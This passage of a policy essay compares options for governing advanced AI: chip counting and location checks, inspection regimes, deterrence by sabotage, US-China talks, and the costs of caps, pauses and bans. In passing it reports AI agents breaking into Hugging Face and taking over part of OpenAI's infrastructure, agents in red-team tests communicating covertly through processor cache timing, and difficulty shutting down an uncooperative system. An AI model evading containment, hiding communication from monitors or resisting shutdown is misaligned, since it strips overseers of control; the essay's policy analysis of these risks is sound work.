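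Governments would next declare their data centres and let foreign inspectors visit. Inspectors could compare chip serial numbers with the factory's records, and check satellite images and electricity use for undeclared sites. Arms inspectors have long done similar work with missiles. Military sites would be the hardest to inspect, since a government might have good reasons to keep foreigners out even if it was obeying the cap. Governments that expected a cap might also hide chips in advance.

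#### Checking location and use

A location check could show whether a declared chip was still in the right country. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and the chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away, and the owner would have to copy the key to another machine to make it seem closer.

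Engineers can already estimate a chip's location by timing its replies, and Nvidia offers software that locates its processors for government audits. It is much harder to build a check that still works when the chip's owner is a government with a good laboratory that wants to extract the chip's secret key. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't establish who is using it, because a developer in Shanghai can rent a chip in Singapore and train a model on it remotely.

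Other mechanisms would restrict the chip itself. Aguirre suggests a meter that counts operations and stops the chip when its licence runs out. Another mechanism would limit how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside a small group, so it could still run models for customers but would be poor for large training runs. Some current chips can prove which software they started with, but that is much less than a meter that a hostile owner could not remove. Even if chips with such a meter went on sale next year, millions of older ones would lack it.

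#### Checking what a training run was

Finally, inspectors would need to know what the chips had computed. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep its training data and intermediate copies of the model. An inspector could then repeat short stretches of the training run and check whether the results matched the fingerprints.

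Inspectors could check randomly chosen stretches of a training run instead of repeating all of it. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches and an inspector checked 60, the chance of missing all the false ones would be 0.95^60, or about 5%. But this method can't detect a second run on undeclared chips, which is why the earlier count of chips matters.

Checking how a model was trained by repeating some of the calculations is still at the research stage. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so an inspector has to distinguish rounding differences from cheating. Companies would not want a foreign official to see their data and methods, though a sealed computer that both governments trusted could do the comparison. Training is also getting harder to separate from ordinary use, because reinforcement learning involves running the model many times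 and scoring its attempts.

| Step | Usable now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Factory and sales records | An agreement that gives inspectors the records |
| Find old chips | Satellite images, power records, site visits | A way to find small hidden stocks, and access to military sites |
| Check location | Timed replies and tracking software | Protection against tampering by a government |
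| Limit use on the chip | Some security features on current chips | Tamper-proof meters and licences |
| Check a training run | The developer's own logs | Independent checks that protect trade secrets |

Barnett suggests that governments that do not trust the monitors could, as a last resort, switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This check is simple and works today, but it stops everyone from using the chips for medicine, business or anything else. Until better monitors exist, governments under a strict cap would have to either give up many of those uses or accept a real chance of cheating.

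### Inspectors, suppliers and saboteurs

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the most familiar model for an inspectorate. Governments declare their nuclear material, and the agency measures it, seals containers and installs cameras. It tries to detect whether anyone has diverted enough to make a bomb, an amount it sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. An AI agency could decide how many missing chips should raise an alarm, but it would have to lower that number as training became more efficient.

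Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, points to the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and were offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. Countries with small AI industries might accept a cap in exchange for access to advanced systems. But the treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept the full inspections it imposes on others. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would free the United States and China from full inspections, even though dangerous training runs are most likely to take place there.

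IAEA inspectors have also missed secret nuclear work. Iraq ran a weapons programme alongside the sites they visited, and they learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that agreed to those powers. If it finds a breach, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, but it cannot itself force the country to comply.

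The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a better model for governing advanced AI in one respect, because its rules apply to great powers as well as small countries. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants and have procedures for protecting trade secrets. Any member can ask them to inspect a suspicious site in another member country at short notice. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. An AI agency might do better to choose some sites for inspection at random.

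International inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of chemical weapons. The next year, Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury. Checking what a country declares is easier than proving that it has hidden nothing. Hidden AI work is a bigger problem for a ban, which one secret project could defeat, than for a cap on resources meant to slow the whole industry.

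Baker also recalls that the Chemical Weapons Convention began with a 1990 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which promised to work towards a global one. That followed in 1993. The United States and China could start the same way. Negotiating the IAEA's statute, by contrast, took more than ten years from the first UN discussions. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a compute cap set at the start of ten years of talks would be nearly 60,000 times weaker by the end.

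A small group of supplier countries could act sooner. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies jointly restricted sales of military technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The MATCH Act moves toward this by having American officials negotiate with allies before imposing controls on foreign companies.

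Clubs have trouble controlling members who can profit from selling to outsiders. In the 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it make quieter submarine propellers, despite CoCom's rules. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, so limiting sales there mainly to serve American strategy would cost the Dutch money. Baker warns that a small club would also lack legitimacy, because a few governments would write the rules for risks that everyone bears. He suggests admitting any country that accepts the controls. More fundamentally, cutting off outsiders does not oblige members to limit their own AI developers.

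#### Deterrence without an agreement

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, proposed a harsher approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any country that comes close to dominating them through AI. The rivals might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, and in the worst case bomb the data centre. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that countries are already in this position.

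In the two-country example, suppose B responds to cheating by destroying A's data centres, which leaves A with −2. Cheating now gives A an average of 5 − 7p, so a 29% chance of being caught is enough to deter it, compared with 50% when B's only response was to resume the race. The threat requires no treaty and applies to a government that would never admit inspectors.

But B has to recognise the dangerous project before it succeeds. A new data centre for a weather service can look much like one for superintelligence, so B's leaders might attack the wrong one. Nuclear deterrence leaves more room for caution, because each side can still retaliate after the other attacks. Under MAIM, a government that waits could lose its chance to respond, so a nervous one has a reason to strike early.

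The effects of sabotage may also not last. Around 2010 a computer virus called Stuxnet destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium, but Iran replaced them and expanded its programme. An AI company could keep copies of a partly trained model and resume training elsewhere. To prevent that, a rival state would have to keep attacking, and bombing another nuclear power's territory could start a much worse war than the one it was meant to avoid.

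Inspections would make these mistakes less likely by showing B which data centres were harmless. The threat of sabotage might persuade governments to accept inspections, but it is a poor substitute for them because nobody has agreed what level of AI development would provoke an attack.

### Smaller agreements and the talks so far

Governments can cooperate on some areas of AI policy without agreeing on a cap. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper on the Institute for Law & AI's website, compares nine areas. The criteria are whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can move to a country with weaker rules, whether some governments lack the skill to regulate alone, and whether different national rules would work badly together.

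The paper finds strong benefits from international work on overseeing compute providers, testing models, monitoring incidents, managing risk and tracing where digital content came from. For example, cloud companies' checks on their customers work better when countries coordinate, since a developer refused in one country can rent in another. The paper finds lower or mixed benefits for rules on who gets chips. One likely reason is that a few supplier countries can restrict chips without everyone else's consent. A shared cap would be different, because each country would need to know how many chips the others had.

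Most of these areas belong to controlled development. Two governments could agree on how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge even if one wanted to ban superintelligence and the other wanted to build it. But an agreement to test together would not require either government to stop after a bad result.

The talks between the United States and China have begun with this kind of cooperation. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and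 competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

That channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might have concluded that the American government was responsible. Washington could have used the channel to explain, but only once it knew what had happened. In July even OpenAI did not know at first, so the channel will work only as well as companies monitor their systems and report what they find.

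Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. News reports of the summit mention no separate session of the new dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

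The military agreement is worth having, but neither country could easily check whether the other was complying. Satellites that can photograph a missile launcher can't show whether an officer considered an AI system's advice or simply approved it. The agreement also doesn't limit how capable the systems may become. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

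The chip controls complicate the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the rule on remote access came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but that would give China more chips before anyone knew whether the inspections worked. It could instead relax them in stages, as inspectors accounted for the chips already in China.

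The United Nations gives other countries a voice but is unlikely to impose limits on the United States or China. On 23 September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the Security Council about the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Baker thought in 2024 that a binding agreement was unlikely in the near term because both countries were reluctant to accept such rules, though a serious accident could quickly change their minds. If officials had already tested the monitors and drafted the inspection rules, they could then act while the political will lasted.

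## What each option costs and whom it empowers

A limit on AI's access to resources would have drawbacks even if every country obeyed it. For example, patients might wait longer for a new drug, and officials might learn much more about who owns which computers. Controlled development also has drawbacks, including the damage if the controls fail.

### Benefits forgone

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank for science and technology policy, objected to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific discoveries, raise productivity and lower families' costs. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that AI already had tangible benefits, while many of the worst risks remained speculative.

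Supporters of a ban reply that existing and specialised systems would remain. Leahy and Alfour want governments to regulate and monitor the useful precursors of superintelligence, among which they count AlphaFold. This answers part of Castro's objection, because the tangible benefits come from systems that people could keep using, while both the benefits and the dangers of superintelligence are forecasts.

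The reply is less convincing about the pause in the same bill. During the pause, a company could not fine-tune an advanced general model for a hospital, even though such a model would be far from superintelligent. Low compute limits can also prohibit specialised systems. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train, so MIRI's draft treaty would have forbidden it.

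A fixed cap on training compute would delay benefits more than it would eliminate them. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If better methods also triple what each operation achieves every year, developers gain a factor of 15 a year. Under a cap set at the size of today's largest training run, they would gain only a factor of 3 a year. An ability that required a 225-fold gain would then arrive after nearly five years instead of two. If a regulator lowered the cap every year to cancel out better methods, the ability might never arrive.

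About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points.

That standard is low, but a delay doesn't automatically meet it. Castro points out that China would not stop just because the United States did. If a Chinese company built the same system in the same year, American patients would have waited and nobody would be safer. This is a good objection to a ban in one country, but not to a treaty that China obeys.

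Of the three options, controlled development gives up the least. The government's order kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June, which hurt businesses that depended on it but had little effect on medical progress. A long review before every release would give up more.

### Compliance and the size of the company

Isolated training, in which a company cuts its AI data centres off from the internet, is among the most burdensome precautions that companies have tried. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that such a company would practically have to move its research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or wherever else they were. He doubted that the extra security would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

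OpenAI's policy is less drastic, because it blocks agents from reaching the live internet but doesn't require researchers to live beside the chips. Enforcing it is still a lot of work. According to UNN, an OpenAI security engineer said on X that thousands of researchers constantly build, change and test the environments that models train in. Any of those changes could open a connection that didn't exist at the last inspection.

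ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI has also reserved "substantial compute" for continuous attacks on its own barriers. In one of these attacks, agents found that they could communicate by changing data in a processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load. A company without very capable models or expert attackers might never have discovered this.

Critics fear that only the largest firms can afford such precautions. Some of the costs are proportional to a company's size. OpenAI's September pause lasted about 11 days, and a company that left 100,000 rented chips idle for that long, at $2 an hour each, would lose about $53 million. A company with 1,000 chips would lose about $530,000. The cost of a security team tracks company size less closely. If a good team cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.5% of a developer's $10 billion budget, but a quarter of a $200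 million budget.

Legislators can exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does. But the exemption is safe only if small developers build less dangerous models, and a small model trained on biological data might be an exception. Cloud companies could instead rent out isolated environments to developers that can't build their own, though one mistake in a shared environment would affect every customer. Small developers also gain when a large one repairs shared software, and OpenAI says it has contributed fixes for flaws its agents found.

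Adler's doubt about acting alone partly supports legislation that binds every large developer. Developers would still bear the expense, and their models might learn less from stored pages than from the live web. UNN notes that nobody yet knows how the two compare.

A compute cap is much cheaper to follow, because developers already plan how many operations a run will take and cloud companies already bill for chips by the hour. Aguirre's version would cost more, since developers would also have to trace the compute behind each answer. Limits on agents' money and network access would move much of the expense to banks and websites. Prohibition would cost a company little if it had never planned to build superintelligence, but it could ruin investors who had paid for data centres in the hope of owning it.

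### Who gains power

A licensing system favours companies that already have lawyers, safety records and contacts in government. It also gives officials something to bargain with. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat after the company insisted on a promise not to use its models for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The label would have forced Amazon, Google, Nvidia and others to cut ties with Anthropic, which sued.

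If Anthropic had also needed a federal licence for its next model, the government could have threatened to withhold the licence. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would make that harder, though not impossible. Reason argues that regulation and state control are both dangerous, and wants developers to build respect for liberty into the models themselves. This safeguard might restrain an official who uses a company's model, but not a government that trains its own.

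Caps can weaken or protect the largest companies, depending on what they limit. A limit on the size of each training run stops the richest company from pulling ahead by spending more, and cheaper chips and better methods then let poorer ones catch up. A freeze on data centres makes existing chips scarce, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google could charge more to rent theirs, while a newcomer could not build its own data centres. The pause in the Sanders bill would also protect incumbents, since a company already selling an advanced model could presumably keep selling it while competitors could not release theirs.

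A ban takes power away from companies but may leave it with the state. Cowan recounts in *The Soldier's Servant* that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The commission also wanted the programme to have the Defense Department's highest priority rating, which lets a contract move ahead of others in a supplier's queue. Congress need not take such advice, but a secret government project is clearly a real possibility. If only the government were allowed to build superintelligence, nobody outside it could compete with it or check its work.

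MIRI's proposed treaties would forbid governments as well to build superintelligence, according to a footnote to *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An American statute should be equally explicit. The summary by Sanders and Casar forbids any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence, but American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless the context shows otherwise. A government lawyer might argue that "entity" does too, and Congress could prevent the dispute by naming federal agencies. Even then, a secret project inside an intelligence agency might go undetected.

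Leaving companies alone also distributes power unevenly. A developer can sell the same model to millions of customers, so the largest developers can recover training costs that would bankrupt a smaller rival. In his office's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders said that humanity's future must not rest with "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Leahy and Alfour quote the head of an AI company who named AI companies themselves among those that might use AI to seize power. Of the three options, a ban would concentrate power the least if it bound every government, though a hidden military exception could make it concentrate power the most.

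### What officials would have to watch

The amount of surveillance needed depends mainly on the size of the smallest cluster that could complete a dangerous run. Suppose only runs of 10^27 operations are dangerous, and 50 sites in the world, each drawing more than 100 megawatts, have enough chips to complete one within a year. Officials could inspect every site monthly, making 600 visits a year, and would need to know almost nothing about anyone else.

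Now suppose 16 H100s are enough. At the power draw Sastry and colleagues give, they would use about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. Officials could no longer use electricity records to distinguish a hidden cluster from a household charging two electric cars. They would have to track chips from buyer to buyer, including second-hand sales, and inspect university departments and small companies.

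If a single gaming card were enough for advanced AI, enforcers would have to inspect people's homes or monitor their computers. Suppose 10 million households have such a card and 100 of them are breaking the law. A monitoring program that caught 99% of offenders and wrongly flagged 1% of the other households would flag 99 offenders and about 100,000 innocent households. Investigators would need a second, probably more intrusive search to tell them apart.

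*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* argues that banning one research programme would be "a drop in the bucket" of state power. Governments already forbid chemical weapons, and nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The page accepts that state intervention should require a strong justification but argues that superintelligence easily provides one. A ban today need not be particularly invasive, because cutting-edge AI requires an extraordinary number of specialised chips. People may be able to do useful AI development on a laptop in about ten years, but only if chips and algorithms are allowed to keep improving.

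This argument is persuasive for a ban that starts now and covers only large clusters, but less so for the decades after that. To keep laptops from becoming dangerous, governments would have to restrict research on algorithms and chips, which would mean monitoring more scientists, though fewer homes. The argument also gets weaker with each year that governments delay the ban.

Controlled development leaves much of the monitoring to companies, and their customers may not notice it. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that analyses customers' material for patterns of serious abuse. The company says its staff cannot see the material and that the system discards it after analysis, keeping only narrow signals about any abuse it detects. If the system works as described, it is a fairly good compromise, but customers have to rely on the company or an auditor to confirm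 that it does.

Identity checks on agents could affect far more people than a high compute cap would. More capable AI can also make ordinary state surveillance cheaper, because a program can read millions of messages that no police force could afford to read. Anyone who opposes a cap on privacy grounds should also count this surveillance risk against continued development.

### Whether a pause stores up a jump

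Some critics of a pause think it could make the eventual danger worse. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. During the pause, companies keep buying chips and researchers keep improving their methods.
2. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this at once.
3. A sudden jump in ability is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps.

At the growth rates used above, chips and methods together would improve by a factor of 225 during a two-year pause. The first new model could then be two years of ordinary progress ahead of the old ones, and nobody would have tested the models in between. The argument is about these skipped steps. It does not show that a pause would lead to stronger AI, because without a pause companies would have had a model at least as capable by then.

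Whether companies would keep buying chips depends on what the pause forbids. If they could still sell access to existing models, they would need hardware to run them, and could later use some of it for training. They would be unlikely to stockpile unused chips, since chips lose much of their value when better ones appear. Methods are more likely to keep improving. When OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold in August, it continued smaller-scale training and testing, and stressed that it had not paused all research.

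A legislature could also freeze hardware, as Sanders's data-centre moratorium largely would. If the stock of chips stayed constant for two years and methods kept tripling what each operation achieved each year, the jump would be ninefold, less than the 15-fold progress of an ordinary year. If methods improved tenfold a year, the jump would be 100-fold, compared with 50-fold in an ordinary year. Leahy and Alfour are therefore right that existing data centres would grow more capable during a construction freeze, but the freeze would still make the jump much smaller.

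A regulator could also restore developers' access in stages after a pause, by limiting each run to three times as many operations as the largest run already tested. Developers would then need three steps to make full use of a 25-fold increase in hardware. The limit would not spread out the gain from better methods, which would all appear in the first run. It would also fail if the pause ended because a treaty collapsed or a new Congress repealed the law, since companies with spare chips would then race to use them.

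The claim that small steps are safer has some support. Companies learned a lot from this year's breaches, and the systems involved were weak enough for people to stop. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such lessons may not carry over to much stronger systems, small steps lose much of their value. A pause also gives researchers time to study existing models. Nobody has tested whether that time would be more useful than experience with slightly stronger ones.

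The argument is therefore strongest against a short pause that covers only the largest training runs, lets chip purchases and research continue, and includes no plan for afterwards. It supports changing the design of a pause more than avoiding one.

### Whether continued development can be undone

A government can repeal a pause quickly, but that would not help people who had already died waiting for a cure. Reversing continued development may be harder. Supporters of controls rely on being able to stop a system that turns out to be dangerous, as the government stopped Fable 5 with Anthropic's cooperation.

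Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that if a company did not cooperate, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to its AI system. Officials might not know where the system was running, and backup generators or batteries could keep it going without the grid. On-site power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go through the courts, and that cutting grid power is at best a weak backstop. They add that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

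Colgan and colleagues expect a power shutdown to be most useful in a middle range of cases, where a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that officials can identify. It would do little against a system whose weights other people had copied.

Experience so far supports both sides. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He thinks something similar could easily happen in financial markets. OpenAI regained control, which shows that a developer can recover from a serious failure, but this is little evidence that one could recover control of a system that plans further ahead than the people trying to stop it.

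Withdrawing a model can also become too disruptive before it becomes impossible. Legion LegalTech went to court within two weeks of losing access to Fable 5. If hospitals and power companies came to depend on a model in the same way, officials would hesitate to switch it off even if they had clear legal authority and the technical means to do so. Requiring such customers to keep a tested alternative would help, but it would reduce the savings that made the model attractive.

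### The five costs side by side

In the table, "evidence" means something has already happened or someone has measured it. "Argument" means a prediction, including calculations from assumed numbers.

| Cost | Controlled development | Resource limits | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits forgone | Short interruptions, such as Fable 5's 18 days offline (evidence) | Slower progress under a cap; less useful agents under access limits (argument) | Whatever superintelligence would bring, and new general models during a pause (argument) |
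| Compliance | High for isolated training (evidence); hardest on smaller developers (argument) | Low for a simple compute cap; higher for banks and websites that check agents (argument) | Low for most companies; large losses for some investors (argument) |
| Concentration of power | Officials can put pressure on a developer that depends on them (evidence); licences favour incumbents (argument) | A cap on runs narrows the leaders' advantage; a construction freeze protects chip owners (argument) | Companies lose power; a secret state project could gain it (argument) |
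| Surveillance | Companies analyse customers' use for abuse (evidence) | Small if only huge clusters matter; severe if home computers do (argument) | The same as for a cap, plus monitoring of researchers (argument) |
| Reversibility | Officials can stop a hosted model if the company cooperates (evidence); nobody can recall every copy of published weights (argument) | Easy to repeal, with a possible jump afterwards (argument) | Easy to repeal, with a larger jump if chips and methods keep improving (argument) |
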